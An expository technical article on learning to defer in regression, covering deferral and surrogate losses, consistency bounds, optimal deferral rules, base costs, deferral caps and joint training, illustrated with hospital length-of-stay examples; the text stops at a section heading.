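# Learning to Defer in Regression and Structured Prediction: Surrogate Losses and Their Guarantees

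## Predictors, experts and surrogate losses

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from past cases whether a trained model or an expert should answer each new one. The expert may be a person or a larger model that costs more to run. The subject grew out of work on classifiers with a reject option, which C. K. Chow began in 1957. In 2018, Madras and colleagues took the expert's own decisions into account, and most of the theory since then concerns classification, where an answer is either right or wrong. The founding results for answers that can be wrong by varying amounts, such as real numbers, date from 2023 and 2024.

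A hospital might want to estimate, on the day a patient arrives, how many days the patient will stay. A model, called the predictor $h$, takes the patient's record $x$ and returns an estimate. A ward doctor, called the expert, could make the estimate instead, and she may know things that aren't in the record. Her time has a fixed price, the base cost $\alpha$. A second learned function, the deferral rule $r$ (also called a rejector or a router), takes the same record and returns a number. If $r(x) > 0$, the system uses the predictor's estimate; if $r(x) \le 0$, it defers to the doctor. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) tested a deferral system on hospital records in *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning*.

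### The deferral loss in classification

Suppose for the moment that the hospital only asks whether the stay will be short, medium or long. Write $y$ for the true class and $m$ for the doctor's answer. The deferral loss, which is the true objective of the whole system, is then

$$L_{\text{def}} = \mathbf{1}[r(x)>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] \;+\; \mathbf{1}[r(x)\le 0]\cdot\big(\alpha+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\big),$$

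where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An error costs 1 whoever makes it, and asking the doctor adds $\alpha$. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, analyse this loss with $\alpha = 0$ and note that a price of asking, even one that varies from case to case, is easy to add. With several experts the second term becomes a sum with one cost per expert, and the deferral rule also picks the expert.

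The best possible behaviour follows from the formula. When the predictor answers, it should give the most probable class, and its expected loss is 1 minus that probability. The doctor's expected loss is 1 minus the probability that she is right about patients with this record, plus $\alpha$. The system should defer whenever the doctor's expected loss is no larger than the predictor's. If the most probable class has probability 0.70 and the doctor is right about 85 per cent of such patients, the system should defer when $\alpha = 0.10$ (expected loss 0.25 against 0.30) but not when $\alpha = 0.20$ (0.35 against 0.30).

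Rejection is the special case of deferral in which declining to answer carries a fixed penalty, whatever the true label. The decision then depends only on the model's class probabilities. With a penalty of 0.20, the model should answer when the top class has a probability above 0.80 and decline otherwise. When the model can defer to a doctor, two patients about whom it is equally unsure may call for different decisions, because the doctor may be good at one kind of case and poor at the other.

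### Deferral as one more class

Since 2020 the usual way to train such a classifier has been to treat "defer" as an additional class. The model produces one score for each of the $K$ real classes and one for deferring, a softmax turns the $K+1$ scores into probabilities $p$, and the system takes the action with the highest probability. Mozannar and Sontag train it with a modified cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$. This is ordinary cross-entropy on the true class, plus a term that also raises the probability of "defer" when the expert was right. At the minimum, each class has its true probability divided by $1+q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability that the expert is right, and "defer" has $q(x)/(1+q(x))$. In the example above that gives 0.38 for the best class and 0.46 for deferring. Dividing by the same number preserves the order, so the highest score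 gives the right decision. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extended the method to multiple experts, with one added class for each, to general bounded costs, and to many other multi-class losses in place of cross-entropy.

The method works, but the shared softmax distorts the class scores. Adding a second doctor who is also right 85 per cent of the time raises the divisor from 1.85 to 2.70. The best class's score then falls from 0.38 to 0.26, although the patient and the best decision are the same. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, analyse five losses of this family and find distortions of this sort in all of them, including losses whose minimum gives the correct decision. They propose a softmax for the classes alone and an independent yes-or-no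 estimate for each expert. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, their loss beat the cross-entropy version in all 36 matched comparisons.

The added class cannot be used when predicting the stay in days. The method needs a score for every possible answer, and a real-valued target has no finite list of answers to which "defer" could be added. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) rule out the method for regression for this reason in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*. One could divide the stay into one-day bins and return to classification, but that solves a different problem, with answers only as fine as the bins.

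They also rule out the older practice of deferring when the model's confidence is low. A classifier's top probability is at least a rough sign of how far to trust it, but a predicted number comes with no such sign. For example, two patients might both have an expected stay of six days, where one is equally likely to stay five days or seven, and the other is equally likely to stay one day or eleven. A perfect predictor of the expected stay returns 6 for both, so its output doesn't show which prediction is riskier.

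So regression needs two functions: $h$ for the answer and $r$ for the decision who gives it. This design is older than the added class. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued for it in 2016, for rejection with two classes, on the ground that a threshold on confidence is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is already the best possible one. It then ran into trouble with more than two classes, where Ni and colleagues showed in 2019 that the natural extensions of the 2016 losses lead to the wrong decisions even at their minimum. The added class was a way round that obstacle. (The obstacle has since fallen: Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, proves guarantees for new multi-class losses with separate functions.)

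### Surrogate losses and consistency

Ideally one would choose $h$ and $r$ to minimise the average deferral loss directly, but the loss depends on $r(x)$ only through its sign. If $r(x)$ moves from 0.3 to 0.2 for some patient, the loss does not change, so the gradient with respect to $r(x)$ is zero and doesn't show how to improve $r$. If it moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the loss jumps from the predictor's error to the doctor's cost. In regression the predictor's error is smooth, since it is a distance and not a 0 or a 1, but it is still multiplied by a factor that switches between 0 and 1 with the sign of $r(x)$. The deferral loss is therefore neither continuous nor convex, and minimising it is computationally hard for most classes of model.

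A surrogate loss replaces the deferral loss with one that gradient methods can minimise. A typical construction replaces the step $\mathbf{1}[r(x)\le 0]$ with a curve such as $\log_2(1+e^{-r(x)})$, which falls smoothly as $r(x)$ grows and never lies below the step. Training then minimises the surrogate, but the hospital cares about the deferral loss, and the two may have different minima. The consistency notions relate minimising the surrogate to minimising the deferral loss, and they differ considerably in how much they guarantee.

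The risk $\mathcal{E}_L(h,r)$ is the expected value of a loss $L$ over the population of cases. The lowest risk that predictors from a class $\mathcal{H}$ and deferral rules from a class $\mathcal{R}$ can reach is $\mathcal{E}^*_L(\mathcal{H},\mathcal{R})$. The excess risk $\Delta_L(h,r)$ is the difference between the two.

A surrogate is **Bayes-consistent** if, for every distribution and every sequence of pairs $(h_n, r_n)$ drawn from all measurable functions (in effect, all functions whatever),

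$$\mathcal{E}_L(h_n,r_n)-\mathcal{E}^*_L \to 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad \mathcal{E}_{L_{\text{def}}}(h_n,r_n)-\mathcal{E}^*_{L_{\text{def}}}\to 0.$$

Bayes-consistency guarantees that driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the deferral risk to its minimum. It gives no rate, so the deferral risk may be far from its minimum even when the surrogate risk is close to its own. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, point out that the property holds only in the limit of infinite data. It also doesn't cover training within a limited class, such as linear models or networks of a given size, which is how all models are trained in practice. Some experimental evidence supports this objection. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, cites work by Long and Servedio from 2013 in which losses that were not Bayes-consistent, but were consistent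 for the class in use, did significantly better than a Bayes-consistent one.

Realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistency is one notion that does refer to the class. It covers only distributions on which some model in the class has zero deferral loss, and it requires that minimising the surrogate within the class also brings the deferral loss to zero. It gives no guarantee for noisy data, which includes most data about patients. It is independent of Bayes-consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) recount that the cross-entropy loss of 2020 is Bayes-consistent but not realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistent.

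An **$\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound** is an inequality instead of a limit. Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced such bounds in 2022. For a predictor and a deferral rule it has the form

$$\Delta_{L_{\text{def}}}(h,r)+\mathcal{M}_{L_{\text{def}}} \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\Delta_L(h,r)+\mathcal{M}_L\big),$$

for every pair in the class and every distribution, where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing concave function with $\Gamma(0)=0$ and the $\mathcal{M}$ terms are minimizability gaps, on which more below. The inequality applies to the imperfect model one actually has. It does not ensure that the class contains a good model, that the optimiser will find a small surrogate risk, or that a low loss on the training sample means a low risk in the population. How tight it is depends on $\Gamma$: for the logistic loss in ordinary classification $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$, so without gaps a surrogate excess of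 0.01 allows a classification excess of up to 0.14. Zhong proves that this square-root behaviour near zero is universal for smooth losses of the common types, though *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) constructs smooth losses with a linear rate.

The **minimizability gap** is the difference between the best risk that a single model in the class can reach and the average of the best risks reachable at each input separately:

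$$\mathcal{M}_L=\mathcal{E}^*_L(\mathcal{H},\mathcal{R})-\mathbb{E}\big[b(x)\big],$$

where $b(x)$ is the lowest expected loss that any pair from the two classes can reach at the input $x$.

For example, suppose there is a predictor but no experts, and the class $\mathcal{H}$ contains only constant predictions. Half the patients on a ward stay two days and half stay eight, and each patient's length of stay can be read from the record. The best constant is 5, with a squared error of 9. For each patient separately, some constant has zero error, so the average of these minima is 0 and the gap is 9.

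The gap is never negative and never exceeds the approximation error, which is the increase in the lowest achievable risk caused by using a limited class. It is zero when the class contains all measurable functions, which is why an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound implies Bayes-consistency. For a limited class the gap can be large, and the bound is then weak, because its right-hand side is $\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_L)$ rather than zero even after training has brought the surrogate risk to the best value in the class. More training cannot reduce the gap, since it depends only on the loss, the class and the distribution; Zhong describes it as something one cannot hope to estimate or minimise. In deferral the gap may be positive even when the class contains a perfect model, so an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound does not imply realizable consistency.

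### Ways of training and ways of deferring

Single-stage training learns $h$ and $r$ together from one surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example of why this can help. The data fall into two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, whose classes no line can separate, while a line does well on the smaller group. A linear predictor trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. If it is trained jointly with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group while the rule sends the larger one to the expert.

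Two-stage training keeps an already trained predictor fixed and learns only $r$. The predictor cannot adapt to the expert, but this is often the only option because retraining may cost too much or the model's owner may not release it.

For real-valued outputs, researchers have followed three lines:

- Joint training. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, did this for rejection at a set price, and Mao and colleagues extended it in 2024 to experts whose errors count.
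- Learning the deferral rule for a fixed predictor, which the same 2024 paper also covers.
- Estimating errors and choosing the smaller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, fit an ordinary regressor to all the data, as if no one could decline to answer, and only then estimate where its expected error exceeds the price of rejection.

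The third line of work also has two stages, but it fits the regressor with ordinary squared error rather than a surrogate for the deferral loss.

When the output is a sequence, a system can defer all of it or only part. The elements of a sequence are called tokens, such as the word pieces in a news summary or the cities in a delivery tour. If the system defers the whole sequence with a single decision, the expert's work grows with the length of the output, even if the model got only one stretch wrong. Partial deferral hands over only some of the tokens, and its form depends on what the expert can do. If the expert can supply one token at a time, Rayan and Tewari let the deferral rule decide at each token, given the input and the prefix, meaning the tokens already produced. Some experts can only complete a sequence that has already been started, such as a route solver that accepts a partial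 tour and fills in the rest. For these experts, the rule picks a single point in the sequence, and the expert produces everything from there on.

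## What deferral costs when errors have sizes

In classification, every error counts as 1. An estimate of the length of a hospital stay can be wrong by half a day or by three weeks, so a deferral loss for such estimates has to weigh the size of the predictor's error, the size of the error made by the doctor it can defer to, and the value of the doctor's time against one another.

### The regression deferral loss

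Mao and colleagues gave the general definition in 2024. For a single expert who answers $g(x)$ it is

$$L_{\text{def}}(h,r,x,y)=L(h(x),y)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)>0]+c(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)\le 0],\qquad c(x,y)=\alpha+L(g(x),y).$$

The function $L$ measures the size of an error. It can be the squared error $(h(x)-y)^2$, the absolute error $|h(x)-y|$ or any other bounded loss (bounding the squared error means assuming a maximum length of stay). The same $L$ applies to the predictor and the expert, and the base cost is added to the expert's error, as in classification. With several experts, expert $j$ has a cost $c_j(x,y)$, usually $\alpha_j+L(g_j(x),y)$. The deferral rule then scores the predictor and each expert, and the one with the highest score answers. The output need not be a single number, since $L$ can add a class error to a numerical one, or measure the error in a whole text or a delivery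 tour.

Suppose a patient stays eight days, the predictor said five, the doctor would have said seven, and the base cost $\alpha$ is 2. Under squared loss, the predictor's loss is 9 and the deferral cost is $2+1=3$. The formula adds $\alpha$ to an error, so $\alpha$ has the same units as that error, which are squared days under squared loss and days under absolute loss.

The cost of deferring, $c(x,y)$, depends on the true label $y$ because the system uses the doctor's answer, and her error depends on how long the patient stays. The cost of a rejection can depend on $x$ alone because no answer is scored after a rejection. The best decision depends only on the average of $c(x,y)$ over the possible stays for a given record, so a function of $x$ equal to that average would lead to the same decisions. That average is not known in advance, but each training record includes an outcome and the doctor's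 answer, so one can compute $c(x,y)$ for each record and leave the averaging to the training.

This requires an expert's answer for every training record, which may itself be expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) budgets these expert queries during training. This budget is separate from any limit on how often the finished system may defer.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that under squared loss, replacing different doctors' answers with their average gives a biased estimate of the true objective whenever the doctors disagree about the same input. Suppose one doctor predicts a stay of four days, another predicts eight, and the patient stays six. The average prediction is exactly right, but whichever doctor is on duty will be wrong by two days, a squared loss of 4. Averaging therefore underestimates the loss from deferring.

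### The optimal rule

As in classification, the best rule compares expected costs. For a patient with record $x$, letting the predictor answer costs $\mathbb{E}[L(h(x),y)\mid x]$ on average, and deferring to expert $j$ costs $\mathbb{E}[c_j(x,y)\mid x]$. The deferral rule picks one of these numbers for each record, and its choice for one record doesn't change the costs for another. The overall risk is therefore lowest if the rule picks the smallest number every time. The predictor should answer when

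$$\mathbb{E}[L(h(x),y)\mid x]\;\le\;\min_j\,\mathbb{E}[c_j(x,y)\mid x],$$

and otherwise the system should defer to the expert with the smallest expected cost. (In a tie both choices cost the same.) If the predictor is still to be chosen, the left side becomes the lowest expected loss that any model in the class can reach at $x$.

For squared loss the left side splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(h(x)-y)^2\mid x]=\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)+\big(h(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big)^2.$$

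The variance is the spread of stays among patients with the same record, and no predictor can remove it. The squared bias is the predictor's avoidable error, and it is zero when $h(x)$ is the expected stay. So if rejecting an input carries a fixed penalty, the best system predicts the expected stay and rejects exactly when the variance exceeds the penalty. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, proved this rule for a constant penalty, and Cheng and colleagues extended it in 2023 to penalties $c(x)$ that vary with the input.

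The two patients from the earlier example both have an expected stay of six days, but their variances are 1 and 25. Under this rule, with a deferral cost of 4, the system predicts for the first patient and defers on the second. The older rule for two classes is a special case. If $y$ is 0 or 1 and equals 1 with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and falls as $p$ moves toward 0 or 1, so a threshold on the variance is also a threshold on the classifier's confidence.

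Denis and colleagues also derive the excess risk of departing from the rule, which has two parts. Wherever the system answers, it incurs the squared distance between its prediction and the true mean. Wherever it wrongly answers or rejects, it incurs the distance between the variance and the price of rejecting. At a price of 4, answering for a patient with variance 4.1 adds only 0.1, while answering for one with variance 25 adds 21. An estimate of the variance can therefore be rough near the threshold without doing much harm.

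When the system can defer to an expert, her expected error plus the base cost replaces the fixed cost of deferring. Suppose a patient's length of stay has a variance of 9, the predictor returns the expected stay, a doctor's expected squared error is 4, and the base cost is 2. The expected loss is $4+2=6$ for deferring and 9 for answering, so the system defers and reduces its expected loss by 3. It would defer to her at any base cost below 5.

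### How the choice of loss can reverse a decision

These numbers don't determine whether to defer under absolute loss, because distributions with a variance of 9 can have different expected absolute errors. Suppose 91 per cent of patients with this record stay 12 days, 4.5 per cent stay 2 days and 4.5 per cent stay 22 days. The best prediction is 12 under either loss. It is off by ten days in 9 per cent of cases, so its expected squared error is 9 and its expected absolute error is 0.9 days. Suppose also that the doctor recognises the unusual patients but is always two days off. Her squared error is 4 and her absolute error is 2 days.

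Under squared loss the system defers, as before. Under absolute loss it should let the predictor answer, because the predictor's loss of 0.9 is less than the doctor's loss of 2, even when her time is free. Squared loss makes one error of ten days as bad as a hundred errors of one day, so it favours an expert who prevents rare large errors, even if she makes many small ones. A hospital that loses one bed-day for every day of error should use absolute loss, while one that can absorb small errors but not large ones has reason to prefer squared loss. The variance rule applies only to squared loss. Under absolute loss the best prediction is the median, and the system should compare the expected distance from the median with the deferral cost.

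### When an expert can help at all

The worked example takes something for granted. A doctor can have an expected squared error of 4, for a stay with variance 9, only if she knows something that isn't in the record. Suppose she works from the record alone, so that her answer is a function $g(x)$. Her error then splits in the same way as the predictor's:

$$\mathbb{E}[(g(x)-y)^2\mid x]=\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)+\big(g(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big)^2.$$

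The expected squared error of the expert's prediction $g(x)$ is never below the variance of $y$ given $x$. A predictor that can be any function can achieve that variance by returning $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, so it never gains by deferring to the expert, even with $\alpha=0$. The same holds for other losses, since the predictor could also return $g(x)$.

Deferral can therefore help only if the predictor's class is too limited to contain the best answer, or if the expert knows something that is not in $x$. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, draw the same distinction and note that both conditions may hold for the same expert.

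Take the limited class first, with an expert who sees only $x$. Subtracting her expected cost from the predictor's shows that deferral pays when

$$\big(h(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big)^2>\big(g(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big)^2+\alpha.$$

The variance has dropped out, so even great uncertainty about a patient's stay is no reason to defer to someone who reads the same record and faces the same uncertainty. Only the predictor's avoidable error counts. In rejection, by contrast, the best system's decision depends only on the variance. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, the predictor is linear, and the experts are neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers that read the same inputs. If the predictor could be any function, the best rule in those experiments would never defer at a positive base cost. The case still matters in practice because people often choose a small predictor to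 save computation.

An expert with outside information is harder to describe. Two patients with identical records may get different answers from her, because she has spoken to both. Given $x$, her answer $M$ is therefore a random quantity, and it may move together with $y$. Write $b=\mathbb{E}[M\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ for her bias. Her expected squared error is the variance of $M-y$ plus $b^2$, which gives

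$$\mathbb{E}[(M-y)^2\mid x]=\mathrm{Var}(M\mid x)+\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(M,y\mid x)+b^2.$$

The best predictor pays $\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)$. Adding $\alpha$ to the expert's error and cancelling the variance that appears on both sides, one finds that deferral beats the best predictor exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}(M\mid x)+b^2+\alpha<2\,\mathrm{Cov}(M,y\mid x).$$

The right side measures how well her answers follow differences in stay between patients with the same record. The left side contains the scatter of her answers, her bias and her price. If her answers are unrelated to the stay among such patients, the covariance is zero and the condition fails at any price.

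In the worked example, suppose the doctor makes the best possible use of her visits to patients, and what she learns there explains 5 of the 9 squared days of variance. Her answers then have variance 5 and covariance 5 with the stay, and $5+0+2<10$, so the system should defer. For an ideal expert like her, the condition reduces to $\alpha<\mathrm{Var}(M\mid x)$, so the base cost must be lower than the variance that her extra knowledge explains. If she knows just as much but always says two days too many, the left side rises to $5+4+2=11$, which exceeds 10, and the system should not defer.

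That seems wasteful, since anyone who knew about the bias could subtract the two days. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, using the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. Its system chooses a correction before consulting an expert, then applies it to whatever the expert says. The correction is a cubic polynomial in the disagreement between expert and predictor, and the system learns it as outcomes come in. While the correction is still poor, a useful expert does not seem worth consulting, and a system that stops asking her also stops learning how to correct her. On four test streams, the method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

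Correction also relaxes the condition for asking. The best linear function of $M$ reduces the squared error below $\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(M,y\mid x)^2/\mathrm{Var}(M\mid x)$, so asking is worthwhile whenever $\alpha$ is smaller than this reduction. The expert's bias no longer matters, and when $\alpha=0$ any nonzero covariance is useful, even a negative one. Alur and colleagues prove a closely related theorem. They group inputs on which no model in a given class can predict the differences in outcome, and within each group they regress the outcome on the expert's answer. If outcomes and answers lie between 0 and 1, the squared error falls below that of every model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance, apart from a small approximation term. The factor 4 appears because the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. In diagnosing collapsed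 lungs from X-rays, they found that physicians were no better than the algorithms on average, yet human judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30 per cent of the patients.

Before building a deferral system, one can test whether experts use information beyond the model's inputs. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) pair cases with nearly identical inputs and swap the experts' answers within randomly chosen pairs. If the answers contain no extra information, swapping should make little difference to their accuracy. If the real answers are more accurate than almost all of the swapped versions, the experts must be using something beyond the inputs. The test showed that emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding used information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate.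 Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an expert has something to add. However, a positive result doesn't show that deferral would help. The test detects that $M$ and $y$ are related given $x$, but plain deferral also needs that relation to outweigh the expert's scatter, bias and price.

### Choosing the base cost

The base cost $\alpha$ represents things such as a doctor's time, a fee or the computing needed to run a larger model. Since these aren't measured in squared days, setting $\alpha$ requires deciding how much a unit of loss is worth. If an estimate takes up €20 of the doctor's time, and the hospital reckons that each squared day of error costs it €10 in badly planned beds, then $\alpha=20/10=2$. The price of the doctor's time is easy to find, but the price of a squared day is a judgment, and the deferral decisions depend on it just as much.

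A base cost is also hard to interpret in squared units, because the improvement it requires depends on the size of the error. With $\alpha=2$, the hospital calls the doctor if she would reduce a typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) from 3 days to less than $\sqrt{7}\approx 2.65$, an improvement of about a third of a day. For a patient with a typical error of 10 days, she only has to reduce it to less than 9.90, an improvement of about a tenth of a day. Under absolute loss, a base cost of half a day requires the same improvement of more than half a day for every patient.

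When the scale of $y$ changes, $\alpha$ has to be rescaled to match. Measuring the stay in hours instead of days multiplies squared errors by 576, so a base cost left at 2 would be close to nothing. If an analyst divides all stays by their standard deviation before training, as is common with neural networks, and that deviation is five days, then 2 becomes $2/25=0.08$. Scale also matters in the experiments of Mao and colleagues, who used the same base costs of 4, 8 and 12 for their three experts on three data sets. A base cost of 4 is 17 per cent of the predictor's mean squared error without deferral on the Airfoil data (23.35), but only 3 per cent on the Concrete data (120.20). The system errors they report leave out the base costs, so they measure accuracy and not the full deferral loss.

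Deferral can't help if the base cost $\alpha$ is at least the predictor's expected loss, because the expert's error can't be negative. Montreuil and colleagues use a cruder bound that doesn't require estimating that loss. If the predictor is never off by more than $R$, deferral can't help under squared loss when $\alpha$ is $R^2$ or more. For a predictor that is never more than ten days off, that means any base cost of 100 or more.

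The price of deferring can vary from case to case, and a doctor may well cost more at night. The system may also pay for information to give the expert. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, let it choose an expert together with a source of advice, such as retrieved documents or extra details about a transaction, with a separate fee for each. For a given expert, a source is worth buying exactly when it reduces her expected loss by more than its fee. The right source can therefore make an expert the best choice when she would not be without advice.

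### A price per deferral or a cap on deferrals

Sometimes deferral has a fixed limit instead of a cost per case. A doctor, for example, may be able to see only 20 patients a day. *Regression Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2019), an early formulation of deferral in regression, allows at most $n$ training cases to go to people and chooses those cases together with the weights of a linear model. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every instance exactly unless P = NP. The problem is NP-hard even if the people make no errors, because it then amounts to finding which corrupted data points a regression should ignore.

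Okati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed predictor, the best rule under the cap subtracts the human's expected loss from the predictor's for each case and defers when the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose that five equally common types of patient have differences of 8, 5, 3, 1 and −2, and that the doctor can see at most 40 per cent of all patients. The system should defer the first two types, and any threshold from 3 up to (but not including) 5 does this. A base cost of 4 would lead to the same decisions, so the threshold acts like a base cost set high enough to keep deferrals within the cap. If the cap were 100 per cent, the threshold would be zero and the system would still keep the fifth type, for whom the predictor is better. For rejection under squared loss, Denis and colleagues show that the corresponding threshold is a quantile of the variance. To reject 10 per cent of cases,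 the system uses the variance that 90 per cent of cases stay below.

A price and a cap can thus describe the same rule, but they require different information, and researchers disagree about which is easier to supply. Denis and colleagues argue that a price is hard to interpret and gives no control over the rejection rate, which can become arbitrarily large. Cheng and colleagues hold that in many real settings a cost is easier to state than a rate. The answer seems to depend on the expert. A company that pays for each call to a larger model already knows the price but has no natural cap, while a ward with one doctor can take only so many cases and would have to invent a price. A price also lets the system decide each case on its own. Under a cap, the decision about one patient depends on the other patients, so the system needs to know the distribution of cases.

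Li and colleagues give a simple way to set the threshold for a cap. The method takes $m$ cases that weren't used to train the predictor and computes a score for each (for rejection, its estimated error). If $\gamma$ is the share of cases that may go to a person, the threshold is the score at position $(1-\gamma)(m+1)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 cases and a cap of 30 per cent, that is the 70th. New cases from the same distribution then stay at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\gamma$, even if the scores are poor estimates, though poor scores send the wrong cases to the doctor. The cases must be fresh because a predictor's errors on its own training data are usually too small, which would put the threshold too low. They don't need labels if the score depends only on the input. With a 30 per cent cap on four data sets, the two versions of the method rejected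 between 26 and 32 per cent of test cases on average. For deferral to an expert, the natural score is the estimated difference between the predictor's loss and the expert's. The guarantee holds only while new patients resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so if a ward sets it in summer, the doctor may get more cases than she can see in the flu season.

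## Training the predictor and the deferral rule together

A predictor trained separately from the deferral rule is also fitted to the patients who will be deferred to the doctor. Advocates of joint training consider this wasteful when no function in the predictor's class fits all patients, as in Mozannar and Sontag's toy example. They would accept larger prediction errors on the deferred patients.

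The earlier ward example illustrates the possible gain from joint training. Half the patients stay two days, half stay eight, and the predictor can only return a constant. Suppose deferring any patient incurs a loss of 3 squared days. Ordinary regression gives the constant 5, with a squared error of 9 for every patient. Deferral has a lower loss, so the best rule for this predictor sends every patient to the doctor, for an average loss of 3. A predictor that returns 2 is exact for the short stays, so the system has to defer only the long ones, and the average loss falls to 1.5. Without deferral, this second predictor would be much worse than the first, with a mean squared error of 18 over the whole ward instead of 9.

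Mao and colleagues describe the same problem as an accumulation of errors. A rule trained afterwards has to work with the first stage's errors, and this is their main explanation for why joint training usually had lower error in their experiments.

Joint training is circular, however, because the rule affects which patients the predictor should fit, and the predictor affects which patients the rule should keep. The surrogate losses in this section handle this by using each function's current output as a weight when training the other.

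### The surrogate for one expert

With a single expert the surrogate loss is

$$\ell_\Phi(h,r,x,y)=c(x,y)\,\Phi(r(x))+L(h(x),y)\,\Phi(-r(x)),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is a non-increasing function that never lies below the step $\mathbf{1}[u\le 0]$, such as the logistic function $\log_2(1+e^{-u})$. Cheng and colleagues introduced this form for squared loss and a price that doesn't depend on the label, and Mao and colleagues generalised it to any bounded loss and cost. The first $\Phi$ replaces the indicator for deferring and the second replaces the indicator for answering, so the surrogate is never smaller than the deferral loss.

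The predictor appears only in the second term, and its gradient is the ordinary gradient of $L$ multiplied by $\Phi(-r(x))$. This factor grows with $r(x)$, so patients count more in the predictor's training the more firmly the rule keeps them, and deferred patients count little. In the rule's training, the weights are $L$ and $c$. A large predictor error pushes $r(x)$ down, toward deferring, and a large deferral cost pushes it up. If the predictor improves on some group of patients, the rule keeps more of them, which raises their weight in the predictor's training.

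To find the value of $r(x)$ that training aims at, fix the predictor and write $\bar c$ for the expected deferral cost at $x$ and $\bar L$ for the predictor's expected loss there. With the logistic $\Phi$, and natural logarithms (which only rescale the loss), the expected surrogate at $x$ is

$$\bar c\,\log(1+e^{-r})+\bar L\,\log(1+e^{r}).$$

Its derivative with respect to $r$ is $(\bar L e^{r}-\bar c)/(1+e^{r})$, which is zero when $e^r=\bar c/\bar L$. The minimiser is therefore

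$$r^*(x)=\log\frac{\bar c}{\bar L},$$

which is positive exactly when deferring costs more than answering. For an expected cost of 6 and an expected model loss of 9, $r^*=\log(6/9)\approx-0.41$, so the system defers, as it should.

This formula contains only expected values, but training can use the error and cost recorded for each past patient, because the surrogate is linear in both and averaging it over patients averages them too. The more obvious method of training a classifier to predict whether the predictor or the doctor has the smaller loss can go wrong, because it ignores the size of the difference. The figures 6 and 9 fit the earlier record, in which 91 per cent of patients stay exactly as long as predicted and 9 per cent are ten days off, while the doctor is always two days off and has a base cost of 2. The predictor has the smaller loss in 91 per cent of these cases, so the classifier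 would never defer. In the surrogate, the few errors of 100 squared days outweigh the many zeros, which favours deferring.

Since $r^*$ is the logarithm of a ratio, it doesn't rank patients correctly when deferrals are capped. Suppose one patient has an expected loss of 9 with the predictor and 6 with the doctor, and another has 2 with the predictor and 1 with the doctor. If the doctor can see only one of them, she should see the first, since that reduces the expected loss by 3 instead of 1. But $r^*$ is −0.41 for the first and −0.69 for the second, so deferring the patient with the lowest score would send her the second.

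The choice of $\Phi$ determines how much the predictor concentrates on the cases it keeps. At the best $r$, the logistic surrogate gives the predictor's loss a weight of $\log_2(1+\bar c/\bar L)$. With a deferral cost of 6, that weight is 2.81 for a patient on whom the predictor's expected loss is 1, and 0.31 for one on whom it is 25. The first patient is kept and counts nine times as much as the second, who is deferred but still affects the predictor. With the hinge function $\Phi(u)=\max(0,1-u)$, the best $r$ is 1 or −1, and the weights are 2 for kept patients and 0 for deferred ones. On the ward, the hinge surrogate reaches its minimum at exactly the constant 2. The logistic surrogate gives the long-stay patients some weight, which moves the minimum to about 2.08 and raises the average deferral loss by only 0.003.

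By symmetry, a constant of 8 (or 7.92) does equally well on this ward, with the short stays deferred, so the surrogate has two minima. It is convex in $h$ for a fixed rule and in $r$ for a fixed predictor, but not in both jointly, so gradient training can settle in the worse minimum. If deferring a short-stay patient incurred a loss of only 1, predicting 8 and deferring the short stays would be better, with an average loss of 0.5. Training that started near 2 would still stay there, with an average loss of 1.5.

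### When the best predictor and rule come out

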